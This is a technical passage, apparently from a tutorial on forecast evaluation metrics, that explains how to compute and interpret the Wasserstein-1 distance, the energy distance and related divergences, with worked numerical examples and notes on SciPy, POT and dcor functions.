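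Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, rewrite the quantile formula in terms of central prediction intervals. At each coverage level, they average the absolute errors of the forecast interval's lower and upper endpoints relative to the true interval. W1 is the mean of this average over all coverage levels from 0 to 100%. For the too-wide forecast, N(0, 1.5²), each endpoint of the 50% interval is off by 0.34 and each endpoint of the 90% interval by 0.82. The mean over all levels is W1 = 0.40.

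### Calculating W1 from two samples

The CDF of a sample is a staircase that rises at each value by that value's share of the total weight. Between neighbouring values both staircases are flat, so the area between them is a sum of rectangles. For two samples, with or without weights, the calculation has four steps:

1. Merge the values of both samples and sort them.
2. Find the width of each gap between neighbouring values.
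3. For each gap, add up the share of each sample's weight at or to the left of the gap's left end. These are the two CDFs.
4. Multiply each width by the absolute difference between the CDFs, and sum the products.

SciPy's *wasserstein_distance* works this way, and caloutils reimplements it for PyTorch. The result is exact for the two samples, whatever their sizes. Ties need no special treatment because the gap between equal values is zero. Sorting takes most of the computing time but is fast enough for samples of a million draws.

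SciPy's documentation gives the example of {0, 1, 3} against {5, 6, 8}:

| Gap | Width | CDF of {0, 1, 3} | CDF of {5, 6, 8} | Width × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
| 3 to 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 6 to 8 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | | | | 5 |

The quantile formula is quicker here. When both samples have n values, each quantile function is constant over steps of length 1/n, so the integral becomes the mean gap between the sorted values:

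$$W_1=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|x_{(j)}-y_{(j)}\right|,$$

where x₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest value of the first sample and y₍ⱼ₎ the j-th smallest of the second. The pairs are 0 with 5, 1 with 6 and 3 with 8, and each gap is 5. Lu (2025), in *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy*, draws this correspondence as a picture, in which each move of the cheapest plan is a rectangle between the two staircases. In the example there are three such rectangles, each 5 long and 1/3 high.

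Sorting matters when the samples overlap. For {0, 10} and {9, 1}, pairing the values in the order given gives a mean gap of 9, but pairing them in sorted order gives 1, which is W1.

If the true distribution has a known quantile function, W1 can be computed without drawing from that distribution. The jth smallest of the n forecast draws is compared with the true quantiles between probabilities (j − 1)/n and j/n. Xia (2026), in *Distribution-free testing of linear type*, gives a simple formula for each of these comparisons when the truth is uniform on [0, 1]. The resulting distance always lies between 1/(4n) and 1/2, so it is never zero, even for the best-placed draws. Xia applies the formula to other distributions by first passing every draw through the true CDF. This measures error in probability instead of in the units of the outcome, so the result is not the W1 of the original draws.

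When both distributions have formulas, a user can evaluate the two CDFs on a grid and apply step 4. *Regional climate risk assessment from climate models using probabilistic machine learning* (2024) uses this sum to compare a model's output with reference data. It pools the output of 800 simulations over the evaluation period at each location, then averages W1 over all locations. Its grid covers the full range of both distributions, which is essential because a narrower grid can underestimate W1. The stray-mass forecast, with 1% of its probability near 20, has a W1 of 0.2, but a grid from −4 to 4 gives only 0.04.

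### A common mistake with SciPy's function

SciPy's *wasserstein_distance* takes outcome values as its first two arguments and, optionally, their weights as the next two. SciPy's *jensenshannon* takes probabilities, so someone who has just calculated a JSD may pass the same two arrays to *wasserstein_distance*. Suppose the possible outcomes are 0, 1 and 2, the forecast probabilities are (0, 1, 0), and the true probabilities are (1, 0, 0). The distance should be 1, but passing only the two probability vectors returns 0, because the function treats each vector as a sample containing two zeros and a one.

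The correct call passes (0, 1, 2) as the values for both distributions, then the two probability vectors as weights, and returns 1. An example in the documentation has values 0 and 1 for both distributions, with weights (3, 1) and (2, 2). The function rescales the weights to (¾, ¼) and (½, ½), so a quarter of the probability moves one unit and the distance is 0.25.

With densities the mistake is harder to notice. On a wide, even grid, the shifted forecast and the truth have almost the same heights in different positions, so passing the heights as values returns nearly 0 instead of 0.5. If the heights match only approximately, the result is a small positive number that looks like a good score. A simple test is to add 10 to every outcome value of one distribution and recalculate. W1 should change by at most 10 for any pair of distributions, and should become exactly 10 if the two were identical.

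Rescaling the weights also hides probability outside the grid, as it does for JSD. With densities as weights on a grid from −4 to 4, the stray-mass forecast gets a W1 of almost exactly zero.

### Units and bounds

W1 has the units of the outcome. *Probabilistic Repair Logistics Modeling for Utility-Scale PV Inverter Fleets Using Event-Driven Simulation* (2026) uses it to compare simulated repair times for solar equipment with recorded ones, and interprets it as the average difference in days between matching quantiles. The recorded times have two peaks and range over two orders of magnitude, so a simulation could match their mean and variance and still have a badly wrong shape.

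Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies W1 by 1.8 but leaves HD and JSD unchanged. The effect of a nonlinear change of variable on W1 can be less obvious. The forecast of log rainfall from the previous section, N(0.5, 1) against a truth of N(0, 1), has a W1 of 0.5 on the log scale and 1.07 in the units of rainfall.

W1's units make a single result easy to explain but complicate averages across inputs. In the regression example, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, an error of 0.2 in the mean gives a W1 of 0.2. At an input with a hundred times as much noise, the same error relative to the noise gives a W1 of 20, which would dominate the average. Dividing W1 by the true standard deviation at each input prevents this, but the result no longer has units. *Quantitative model validation techniques (2012)* also objects that the area metric has no natural threshold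 for accepting or rejecting a model. The threshold has to come from the application, such as the number of days by which a repair schedule can slip.

In *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013) list properties that Ferson and colleagues wanted from a validation metric: it should have physical units, respond to every feature of the distributions, and reduce to the absolute error |x − y| when both distributions are single values. W1 has all three, but Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show that it can give a wrong forecast a better score than the correct one when only a few observations are used in place of the true distribution.

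W1 reduces to the absolute error, so it has no upper limit. When the truth is N(0, 1), forecasts of N(8, 1) and N(80, 1) have W1 values of 8 and 80, while HD rounds to 1.000 for both. W1 can also be infinite, as it is for every normal forecast when the truth is a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite mean. Ramdas and colleagues therefore restrict their definition to distributions with finite means, though the area between two CDFs can be finite even for distributions without finite means. For example, two Cauchy distributions with the same spread and centres one unit apart differ by 1 at every quantile, so the area between their CDFs is 1.

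If all outcomes lie in a range of length R, then W1 is at most R times the total variation distance (TV). This is because the probability that the two distributions share can stay where it is, and the remaining probability, which equals TV, has to move a distance of at most R. For a forecast of a percentage between 0 and 100, a TV of 0.05 therefore limits W1 to 5 percentage points.

A small W1 does not imply a small TV. If a method draws from the correct continuous distribution and rounds each draw to two decimals, no value moves more than 0.005, so W1 is at most 0.005. TV is still 1, as it is for any discrete forecast of a continuous outcome. But for whole-number outcomes, such as counts of hospital admissions, TV is at most W1, because any probability that moves must move at least one unit.

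### What W1 guarantees about expected values

Suppose a user cares about the average of some function φ of the outcome, such as a cost, and φ never changes by more than one unit when the outcome changes by one. Under any plan, |φ(X) − φ(Y)| is at most |X − Y|. Averaging over the cheapest plan gives

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_F[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_G[\varphi]\right|\le W_1(F,G).$$

If the slope of φ is at most L in absolute value, the bound becomes L times W1. For example, suppose a grid operator pays £50 for each megawatt-hour by which demand exceeds supply. A demand forecast with a W1 of 3 megawatt-hours then gives an expected cost that is wrong by at most £150, at any level of supply.

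No smaller bound would work for every such function. If φ rises with slope 1 wherever G(x) is above F(x), and falls with slope 1 wherever F(x) is above G(x), then the difference between its averages under the two distributions is the integral of |F(x) − G(x)|, which is W1. W1 is therefore the largest error in the average of any function with slope between −1 and 1. Kantorovich and Rubinstein developed this view of the distance, called its dual form.

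The mean is the simplest case, with φ(x) = x, so the error in the mean never exceeds W1. The two are equal when one CDF is never below the other. This is true of the shifted forecast, whose mean is wrong by 0.5, and the stray-mass forecast, whose mean is wrong by 0.2. The too-wide forecast has the correct mean, but its W1 is 0.40.

The quantile formula also limits the error in tail averages, such as the expected shortfall, which risk managers use to measure the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. The quantile errors in that 5% cannot add up to more than W1, so the error in their average is at most W1/0.05, or 20 times W1. For the stray-mass forecast the limit is 4. The average of its highest 5% is 5.7, against a true value of 2.1, so the actual error is 3.7, close to the limit.

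The guarantee does not cover the average of x², because the slope of x² is unbounded, or the probability of an event, because that is the average of a function that jumps between 0 and 1. However, W1 still limits the error in the probability of exceeding a threshold if the true density never exceeds some value m. If the CDFs differ by d at some point, the gap takes a distance of at least d/m to close on at least one side, because the slope of the true CDF is at most m. The area between the CDFs, which is W1, is therefore at least d²/(2m), so d is at most √(2m·W1). With a truth of N(0, 1) and a W1 of 0.01, every threshold probability is correct to within 9 percentage points. HD controls threshold probabilities more tightly, since an HD of 0.01 limits the error to 1.4 points.

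### Two normal distributions and higher orders

The u-quantile of a normal distribution is its mean plus its standard deviation times the u-quantile of N(0, 1). The difference between the quantiles of two normals is therefore itself a normal variable, and W1 is the average of its absolute value. Writing a for the absolute difference between the means and b for the absolute difference between the standard deviations, Resin and colleagues give a formula equivalent to

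$$W_1=a\left(2\Phi(a/b)-1\right)+b\sqrt{2/\pi}\;e^{-a^2/(2b^2)},$$

where Φ is the CDF of N(0, 1). When b = 0, W1 is simply a. For the shifted forecast, a is 0.5 and b is 0, so W1 is 0.5: every quantile is half a unit too high. For the too-wide forecast, a is 0 and b is 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 0.798 = 0.40. A forecast with both errors, N(0.5, 1.5²), has a W1 of 0.58. This is less than the sum of the separate values, 0.90, because the two errors partly cancel in the lower tail.

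The Wasserstein distance of order p averages the p-th power of the quantile differences and then takes the p-th root:

$$W_p(F,G)=\left(\int_0^1\left|F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)\right|^p du\right)^{1/p}.$$

Wasserstein distances of higher order p give more weight to the largest differences. The stray-mass forecast has a W1 of 0.2 and a W2 of about 1.7, because 1% of its quantiles are wrong by about 17. Resin and colleagues show that, for symmetric distributions, sensitivity to errors in spread increases with p. For two normals, W2 is √(a² + b²), which is 0.5 for both the shifted and the too-wide forecasts.

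|F(x) − G(x)| can replace the quantile difference only when p = 1. Integrating the squared CDF difference gives the Cramér distance, not the square of W2. Lu's statement that W1 is equivalent to the energy distance in one dimension is wrong because W1 integrates absolute differences between CDFs, while the energy distance depends on squared differences.

Software differs in whether it takes the p-th root. Schuhmacher's *Compute the Wasserstein Distance Between Two Univariate Samples* documents an R function that does. *Source code for ot.lp.solver_1d*, by Flamary, Courty and Bonet, shows that the Python library POT does not. Its function *wasserstein_1d* returns W1 by default but the p-th power of the distance at higher orders, and *emd2_1d* uses squared costs unless the user changes the setting. For {0, 1, 3} against {5, 6, 8}, *emd2_1d* returns 25 by default instead of 5. The example in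 its documentation does not reveal this, because only one value moves, by a distance of 1, and the result is 0.5 with or without squaring.

### Several dimensions

The CDF formula relies on the order of points on a line, where probability has to pass through every point between its start and its destination. In a plane, it can go around, and there is no single order in which to sort the draws. The first Wasserstein distance is still the smallest total of probability times straight-line distance over all plans that turn one distribution into the other. For n forecast draws and m true draws, a plan is an n × m table of non-negative numbers giving the probability moved from each forecast draw to each true draw. Each row must add up to the weight of its forecast draw, and each column to the weight of its true draw. The objective and constraints are linear, so standard linear programming solvers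 can find the minimum.

SciPy's *wasserstein_distance_nd*, added in version 1.13.0, solves this program. Each row of its input is one draw and each column is one component of the outcome. In the documentation's first example, the forecast draws are (0, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 5), and the true draws are (3, 2, 3) and (4, 2, 5). Matching them in the order listed moves each draw by 3, while the opposite matching moves them by 3.65 on average, so the function returns 3.0.

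The size of the table limits the method. With 1,000 draws on each side, it has a million entries, and Ramdas and colleagues note that the computing time of exact methods grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of draws. Lu's timing tests stop at 512 draws. Ramdas and colleagues also describe a faster approximation. It adds a term to the objective to favour spreading probability over many routes, then finds the plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix.

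Calculating W1 separately for each component takes even less computation, since the sorting method applies, but it ignores how the components vary together. Suppose tomorrow's temperature and electricity demand each have the distribution N(0, 1) after rescaling, with a correlation of 0.9, and the forecast has the correct distribution for each but a correlation of −0.9. Both separate distances are zero, even though the forecast associates high demand with cold days when it actually tends to occur on hot days.

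## The energy distance, computed from cumulative distribution functions

W1 adds up the absolute gap between two CDFs. The energy distance (ED) is based on the integral of the squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight and small ones less. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, trace this integral to a 1928 paper by Harald Cramér. Székely reached the same quantity from the distances between random draws, by analogy with Newton's gravitational potential energy, which explains the name.

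### Three average distances

Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast F, and Y and Y′ two independent draws from the truth G. The squared energy distance is

$$\mathrm{ED}^2(F,G)=2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|-\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|.$$

E|X−Y| is the average gap between a forecast draw and a true draw. It is positive even for a perfect forecast, because two draws from the same distribution rarely coincide. E|X−X′| is the average gap between two forecast draws, and E|Y−Y′| is the average gap between two true draws. When F equals G, all three averages are equal and the expression is zero.

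For the shifted forecast, N(0.5, 1), and a truth of N(0, 1), a forecast draw and a true draw are 1.198 apart on average. Two draws from the same distribution are 1.128 apart on average, whether both come from the forecast or both from the truth. The squared energy distance is therefore 2.396 − 2.257 = 0.140, and the energy distance is its square root, 0.374.

The link to CDFs comes from counting which points lie between two draws. The length |X − Y| is the integral over x of an indicator that equals 1 when x separates X from Y. Either X is at most x and Y is above it, which has probability F(x)(1 − G(x)), or the reverse, which has probability G(x)(1 − F(x)). Averaging gives

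$$\mathbb{E}|X-Y|=\int\left[F(1-G)+G(1-F)\right]dx.$$

Setting G = F gives E|X−X′| = 2∫F(1 − F)dx, and the same step gives E|Y−Y′| = 2∫G(1 − G)dx. In the combination that defines the squared energy distance, the terms linear in F and G cancel, which leaves 2F² − 4FG + 2G² under the integral:

$$\mathrm{ED}^2(F,G)=2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-G(x)\right)^2dx.$$

At x = 0.25, for instance, the shifted forecast has a CDF of 0.401 and the truth 0.599. This point falls between a forecast draw and a true draw with probability 0.519, and between two draws from the same distribution with probability 0.481. Twice the difference between these probabilities is 0.078, which equals twice the squared gap between the CDFs (2 × 0.197²).

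The CDF formula also works in some cases where the average distances are infinite. If the truth is a Cauchy distribution and the forecast is normal, E|X−Y| and E|Y−Y′| are both infinite, so their difference is undefined. The gap between the CDFs shrinks like 1/|x| in the tails, so its square still has a finite integral, although W1 is infinite.

### Squared or not, doubled or not

Sources differ on whether "energy distance" means the squared form or its square root. SciPy's *energy_distance* returns the root, while the Python package dcor returns the squared form. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) uses "energy distance" for the squared form and "Cramér distance" for ∫(F − G)²dx, which is half the squared form. Székely and Rizzo, who originated the energy distance, gave the name to the squared form in 2013 but to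 the root in *Energy distance* (Rizzo and Székely, 2016).

The squared energy distance is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), one of a family of distances used in machine learning, with the kernel −|x − y|. Colasanto, Focardi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Rates of MMD Empirical Estimation with Power Kernels*, put a factor of ½ in front of the squared form, so in one dimension their version is the Cramér distance. *Distribution-Conditioned Transport* (2026), which compares generated samples with real ones, reports the squared form as "energy distance".

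| Quantity | Used by | Value for the shifted forecast | How to convert it to ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(2∫(F − G)²dx) | SciPy; Rizzo and Székely; Kanazawa and Gupta | 0.374 | No change |
| 2∫(F − G)²dx | Székely and Rizzo; Bellemare and colleagues; dcor; *Distribution-Conditioned Transport* | 0.140 | Take the square root |
| ∫(F − G)²dx, the Cramér distance | Bellemare and colleagues; Resin and colleagues | 0.070 | Double it, then take the square root |
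| √(∫(F − G)²dx) | Colasanto and colleagues | 0.264 | Multiply by 1.414 |

Taking the square root can change how a result looks. Ramos-Carreño and Torrecilla (2023), in *dcor*, compare the horizontal and vertical coordinates of 1,000 points scattered around a ring. The two coordinates have the same distribution, and the package gives an energy distance of 0.00152. SciPy, which returns the square root, would give 0.039 for the same data.

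Squared and unsquared energy distances can be converted into each other for a single pair of distributions, but their averages over many inputs cannot. Suppose a forecast has squared energy distances of 0.01 and 0.25 at two inputs. The energy distances are 0.1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.3, but the square root of the mean squared distance is about 0.36. A reader therefore cannot recover the mean energy distance from a paper that reports only the mean squared distance.

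Resin and colleagues also call the Cramér distance the integrated quadratic distance. Replacing the true distribution with a single observed value turns it into the continuous ranked probability score. The similarly named Cramér–von Mises criterion integrates the squared gap over the probability of G instead of over x, so it has no units and does not depend on how far misplaced probability lies from where it should be.

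### Only the root is a metric

The energy distance is √2 times the square root of the integrated squared difference between two cumulative distribution functions, so it obeys the triangle inequality for the same reason that Euclidean distance does. The squared energy distance can violate it. For example, take three normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0, 0.5 and 1. The squared energy distance from the first to the third is 0.542, but the squared distances from the first to the second and from the second to the third add up to only 0.279. With the square root, the distance from the first to the third is 0.736, which is less than the sum of the other two, 0.747 (0.374 each before rounding). Ramos-Carreño and Torrecilla call the energy distance a metric but define it without the square root, so the number their function returns is not a metric.

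A user who relies on the triangle inequality because simulator replications stand in for the truth has to work with the root.

The squared form has the compensating advantage of being in the same units as the outcome, because it combines three average distances between outcomes. For a temperature forecast it is in degrees, as W1 is, while its root is in square roots of degrees, which have no natural meaning. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies the squared form by 1.8 and the root by about 1.34.

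Units affect averages over inputs too. In the regression example, an error of 0.2 in the mean gives a squared energy distance of 0.056 and an ED of 0.236. At an input with a hundred times as much noise, the same error relative to the noise gives 5.6 and 2.36. Noisy inputs therefore dominate an average of ED less than an average of the squared energy distance or of W1.

### Calculating the distance from two samples

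For two samples, the calculation uses the merged and sorted values, as for W1, but squares the difference between the CDFs on each gap before multiplying by the gap's width. Doubling the sum of these products gives the squared energy distance, and its square root is ED.

SciPy's documentation gives the example of a point mass at 0 and one at 2. The only gap has width 2, and on it one CDF is 1 and the other is 0. The sum is 2, twice the sum is 4, and the square root is 2. The formula with three averages gives the same result. The two points are always 2 apart and neither distribution has any spread, so the squared distance is 2 × 2 − 0 − 0 = 4. The documentation shows 2.0000000000000004 because of rounding.

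A second example there uses weights. Both distributions have the values 0 and 8, with weights (3, 1) and (2, 2), so their CDFs between 0 and 8 are ¾ and ½. The squared difference is 1/16, multiplying it by the width of 8 gives ½, and the distance is √(2 × ½) = 1.

The samples {0, 1, 3} and {5, 6, 8}, whose W1 is 5, have several gaps between consecutive values. Multiplying the width of each gap by the squared difference between the CDFs there gives 1/9, 8/9, 2, 4/9 and 2/9, which add up to 11/3. The squared energy distance is twice that sum, 22/3, so ED is 2.71. The average distances again give the same result. Values from different samples are 5 apart on average, and two values drawn with replacement from the same sample are 4/3 apart on average, so the squared energy distance is 2 × 5 − 2 × 4/3 = 22/3.

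Users can also calculate the three averages directly from all pairs, as dcor does. With 10,000 draws on each side, this requires three tables of 100 million distances, or 800 megabytes per table at standard precision. Sorting avoids the tables. Székely and Rizzo give a shortcut for the average distance within a single sample, which needs only the sorted values:

$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|=\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(2k-1-n)\,x_{(k)}.$$

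This average includes the zero distance from each draw to itself. The dcor package has an option that leaves those zeros out, which removes a bias but can make the estimate negative.

SciPy's *energy_distance* has the same arguments as its *wasserstein_distance*, so passing two lists of probabilities as the values causes the same silent error.

### Formulas for a known truth

The average distance between two independent normal draws has a closed form, because their difference is also normal. Write a for the absolute difference between the means, and r for √(σ₁² + σ₂²), the standard deviation of X − Y. Doubling the Cramér distance that Resin and colleagues give for two normals leads to

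$$\mathrm{ED}^2=2a\left(2\Phi(a/r)-1\right)+2r\sqrt{2/\pi}\;e^{-a^2/(2r^2)}-\frac{2(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

For the shifted forecast, a = 0.5 and r = √2. The three terms are 0.276, 2.120 and 2.257, which give a squared energy distance of 0.140 and an ED of 0.374. The too-wide forecast, N(0, 1.5²), has a = 0 and r = 1.80, which give a squared energy distance of 0.056 and an ED of 0.236.

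The CDF of the stray-mass forecast differs from the true CDF by 1% of the difference between the CDFs of N(20, 1) and N(0, 1). The squared energy distance between those two normals is 37.7. Because the squared energy distance scales with the square of the CDF difference, the forecast's squared energy distance is 0.01² × 37.7 ≈ 0.0038, and its ED is 0.061.

When the forecast is a set of draws and the truth has a formula, only the forecast needs sampling. For a truth of N(μ, σ²) with density g and CDF G, Székely and Rizzo give the average distance from a fixed value x to a true draw:

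$$\mathbb{E}|x-Y|=2(x-\mu)G(x)+2\sigma^2g(x)-(x-\mu).$$

Averaging this over the forecast draws gives E|X−Y|, and E|Y−Y′| is 2σ/√π. Suppose the forecast is "exactly 14 degrees" and the truth is N(14, 2²). Then E|X−Y| is 1.60 and E|Y−Y′| is 2.26. The forecast has no spread, so the squared energy distance is 2E|X−Y| − E|Y−Y′| = 3.19 − 2.26 = 0.93 degrees.

Their corresponding formula for a uniform distribution on [a, b] contains −x where it should have −(x − a), so it is correct only for a = 0. For a uniform distribution on [10, 11] and x = 10, it gives an average distance of −9.5 instead of 0.5.

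### Bounds

The energy distance has no upper limit. When the truth is N(0, 1), the energy distance is 3.71 for a forecast of N(8, 1) and 12.6 for a forecast of N(80, 1). The squared values are 13.7 and 157.7. Far from the truth, each additional unit of error in the mean adds 2 to the squared energy distance.

If all outcomes lie in a range of length L, the CDFs differ only within that range, and by at most 1, so ED is at most √(2L).

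Because |F − G| never exceeds 1, its square never exceeds |F − G| itself. It follows that

$$\mathrm{ED}^2\le 2\,W_1.$$

Bottou, Arjovsky and colleagues (2017), in *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling*, prove this bound and show that it is tight. Two point masses reach it. When they are placed at 0 and 2, for example, W1 is 2 and the squared energy distance is 4. *From Kinetic Theory to AI* (2025) proves the bound in any number of dimensions for distributions with densities.

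A short argument covers every case in which W1 is finite. Draw two independent pairs, (X, Y) and (X′, Y′), from the cheapest transport plan. X and Y′ are then independent, so their average distance is the cross term in the squared energy distance. The distance from X to Y′ is at most the length of a detour through X′, and also at most the length of a detour through Y. Averaging the two inequalities and adding them gives

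$$2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y'|\le\mathbb{E}|X-X'|+\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|+2W_1.$$

For most forecasts, ED² is far below this limit. The stray-mass forecast has a W1 of 0.2, so its limit is 0.4, about a hundred times its ED² of 0.0038. In one dimension, replacing the 1 in the argument with d, the largest gap between the CDFs, gives the tighter bound ED² ≤ 2d·W1. For this forecast, d is 0.01, so the bound is 0.004.

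A bound in the other direction needs a limited range. If all outcomes lie in a range of length L, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$W_1\le\sqrt{L/2}\;\mathrm{ED}.$$

For a forecast of a percentage between 0 and 100, W1 is at most 7.07 times the ED. If the ED is 0.1, W1 is at most 0.71 percentage points, and so is the error in the mean.

If the range is unlimited, a small ED does not guarantee even a roughly correct mean. Suppose a forecast is perfect except that it puts 0.1% of its probability around 1,000. Its mean is wrong by 1 and its W1 is 1, but its ED is 0.045. If it instead puts 0.01% around 10,000, its mean is still wrong by 1, but its ED falls to 0.014.

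The quantities that ED does protect are averages of functions that change over a limited stretch of outcomes. Integrating by parts turns the error in the average of φ into an integral of its slope φ′ times the gap between the CDFs, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_F[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_G[\varphi]\right|\le\frac{\mathrm{ED}}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\int\varphi'(x)^2dx}.$$

Bellemare and colleagues give the general form of this result, in which the distance is the largest such error over a class of functions. The grid operator from the W1 example pays £50 for each megawatt-hour of shortfall. Suppose its contract caps the payment at 20 megawatt-hours. The squared slope of the cost function then integrates to 50,000, so a forecast with an ED of 1 gives an expected cost that is wrong by at most £158. Without the cap, the integral is infinite and ED gives no finite bound, whereas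 W1 limits the error in both cases.

Like W1, ED limits the error in threshold probabilities. If the true density never exceeds m and the CDFs differ by d at some point, the argument used for W1 shows that ED² is at least 2d³/(3m). For example, if the truth is N(0, 1) and ED is 0.01, every forecast threshold probability is within 3.9 percentage points of its true value.

### A coefficient between 0 and 1

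An ED of 0.374 is hard to judge without knowing the scale of the outcome. Rizzo and Székely recommend dividing the squared form by twice the average distance between a forecast draw and a true draw:

$$H=\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|-\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|}{2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|}.$$

Neither the numerator nor the two averages subtracted in it can be negative, so H lies between 0 and 1. It is zero only when the distributions are the same. Changing the units multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so H has no units.

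H is 0.058 for the shifted forecast, 0.86 for a forecast of N(8, 1) and 0.99 for N(80, 1). It reaches 1 only if both distributions are single points at different places.

H penalises vague forecasts only lightly because widening the forecast also increases the denominator. If the truth is N(0, 1) and the forecast is N(0, σ²), H rises with σ above 1 but never exceeds 1 − 1/√2, or 0.293. A forecast with a standard deviation of a million therefore gets a lower H than N(8, 1). H is useful for describing the size of a difference, but ED or its square is safer for ranking forecasts.

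### Exponents between 0 and 2

Székely and Rizzo extend the definition by raising each distance to a power α:

$$\mathrm{ED}_\alpha^2=2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|^\alpha-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|^\alpha-\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|^\alpha.$$

For any α between 0 and 2, the result is positive unless the distributions are the same. Smaller exponents are useful for outcomes with heavy tails, because only the average of |x − y|^α needs to be finite. For a Cauchy distribution, any α below 1 works. Colasanto and colleagues trace the underlying property of |x − y|^α to two papers that Isaac Schoenberg published in 1938.

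At α = 2, the variances cancel and the expression becomes twice the squared difference between the means. It is 0.5 for the shifted forecast and zero for the too-wide forecast, even though the latter's standard deviation is 50% too large. Above 2, the expression can be negative. With α = 4, the too-wide forecast gets −9.4, which would rank it above a perfect forecast, which gets 0. The dcor package accepts any exponent but prints a warning when it is not strictly between 0 and 2.

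### Several dimensions

For an outcome with several components, the definition stays the same except that |X − Y| becomes the straight-line distance between two points. Calculating the energy distance only requires averaging distances between pairs of draws, so it needs no optimisation, unlike W1. SciPy's function handles only single quantities, while dcor accepts vectors, with one draw in each row.

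The Cramér distance does not extend in the same way. The joint CDF of two components at (x, y) is the probability that the first is at most x and the second is at most y, so it depends on the directions of the axes. Suppose the truth is (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability, and the forecast is (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability. The joint CDFs differ by ½ on a square of area 1 and agree elsewhere, so the integrated squared difference is 0.25. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the distances between the points unchanged, but the CDFs then differ over an infinitely long strip and the integral is infinite.

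The rotation does not change the energy distance because straight-line distances do not depend on the axes. In the example, a forecast point is always 1 away from a true point, and two draws from the same distribution are 0.707 apart on average. The squared energy distance is 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.707 = 0.586.

It is less obvious that the multivariate form is never negative and is zero only for equal distributions. Székely and Rizzo prove it by rewriting the expression with characteristic functions. The characteristic function of F at t, written f̂(t), is the average of exp(i t·X) over draws from F, and it determines the distribution completely. In d dimensions,

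$$\mathrm{ED}^2=\frac{1}{c_d}\int\frac{|\hat f(t)-\hat g(t)|^2}{|t|^{d+1}}\,dt,$$

where c_d is a constant that equals π in one dimension. The integrand is a square divided by a positive number, so the integral can be zero only if the characteristic functions agree. Székely and Rizzo also show that, under mild conditions, this weight is the only one that makes the result independent of rotations and proportional to the scale of the outcome.

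We can also project both distributions onto a line and calculate the one-dimensional squared energy distance between the projections. *Generative Sliced MMD Flows with Riesz Kernels* (2023) proves that the multivariate squared energy distance is a constant times the average of this quantity over all directions. In the plane the constant is π/2. The average weights every direction equally, so the energy distance does not depend on the choice of axes.

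Averaging over directions also detects errors in how the components vary together. In the example of four points, the two distributions have identical projections onto either axis but different projections onto the diagonal. The forecast of temperature and electricity demand with a correlation of −0.9 instead of 0.9 has a W1 of zero for each component but an ED of 0.49.

Rotating the outcomes leaves the energy distance unchanged, but changing the units of a single component alters it. If temperature is in degrees and demand is in megawatt-hours, with values in the thousands, demand determines nearly all of the straight-line distance between points. Recording demand in gigawatt-hours would give temperature most of the weight. Dividing each component by its true standard deviation before calculating the energy distance makes the result independent of the units.

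## Computing the distances from draws of the forecast

Many forecasting methods supply neither a density nor a CDF. For example, the method in *Variational Streaming Flow* (Hsu, Gwak and colleagues, 2026) turns each random vector it draws into one possible future of a physical system by stepping a learned equation forward in time. The user has only these draws from the forecast F, and so must calculate each distance from a finite sample.

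### Why JSD and HD need bins or smoothing

A continuous truth gives zero probability to any finite set of draws, so HD and JSD computed from the raw draws are 1 however good the forecast is, and both need bins or smoothing first. W1 and ED compare CDFs, so they can use the raw draws.

To compute HD or JSD, we can divide the line into k bins and compare the forecast's bin probabilities with the true ones. The forecast's probability for a bin is its share of the draws, and the true probability is the true CDF at the bin's upper edge minus the true CDF at its lower edge. The outermost bins should extend to infinity, so that a stray draw at 20 still counts.

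Bins that are too wide hide errors, because any difference between the forecast and the truth inside a bin disappears. With ten bins that each hold a tenth of the true probability, the HD of the too-wide forecast falls from 0.198 to 0.155 even with unlimited draws. With two bins that meet at zero, it falls to 0, because both distributions put half their probability on each side.

Bins that are too narrow make the distance too large. As the width shrinks, each draw ends up alone in its bin, most bins are empty, and the distance rises towards 1.

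### The sampling floor of a histogram

Even a perfect forecast gets a positive distance when a finite number of draws represents it. This sampling floor has a simple formula for the binned HD. Let pᵢ be the true probability of bin i and p̂ᵢ the share of the n draws that land in it. If the difference is small, √p̂ᵢ − √pᵢ is about (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)/(2√pᵢ), so

$$\mathrm{HD}^2=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\sqrt{\hat p_i}-\sqrt{p_i}\right)^2\approx\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(\hat p_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

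The number of draws in bin i has a binomial distribution, so the average of (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Each term of the sum then averages (1 − pᵢ)/n. The pᵢ add up to 1, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{HD}^2]\approx\frac{k-1}{8n}.$$

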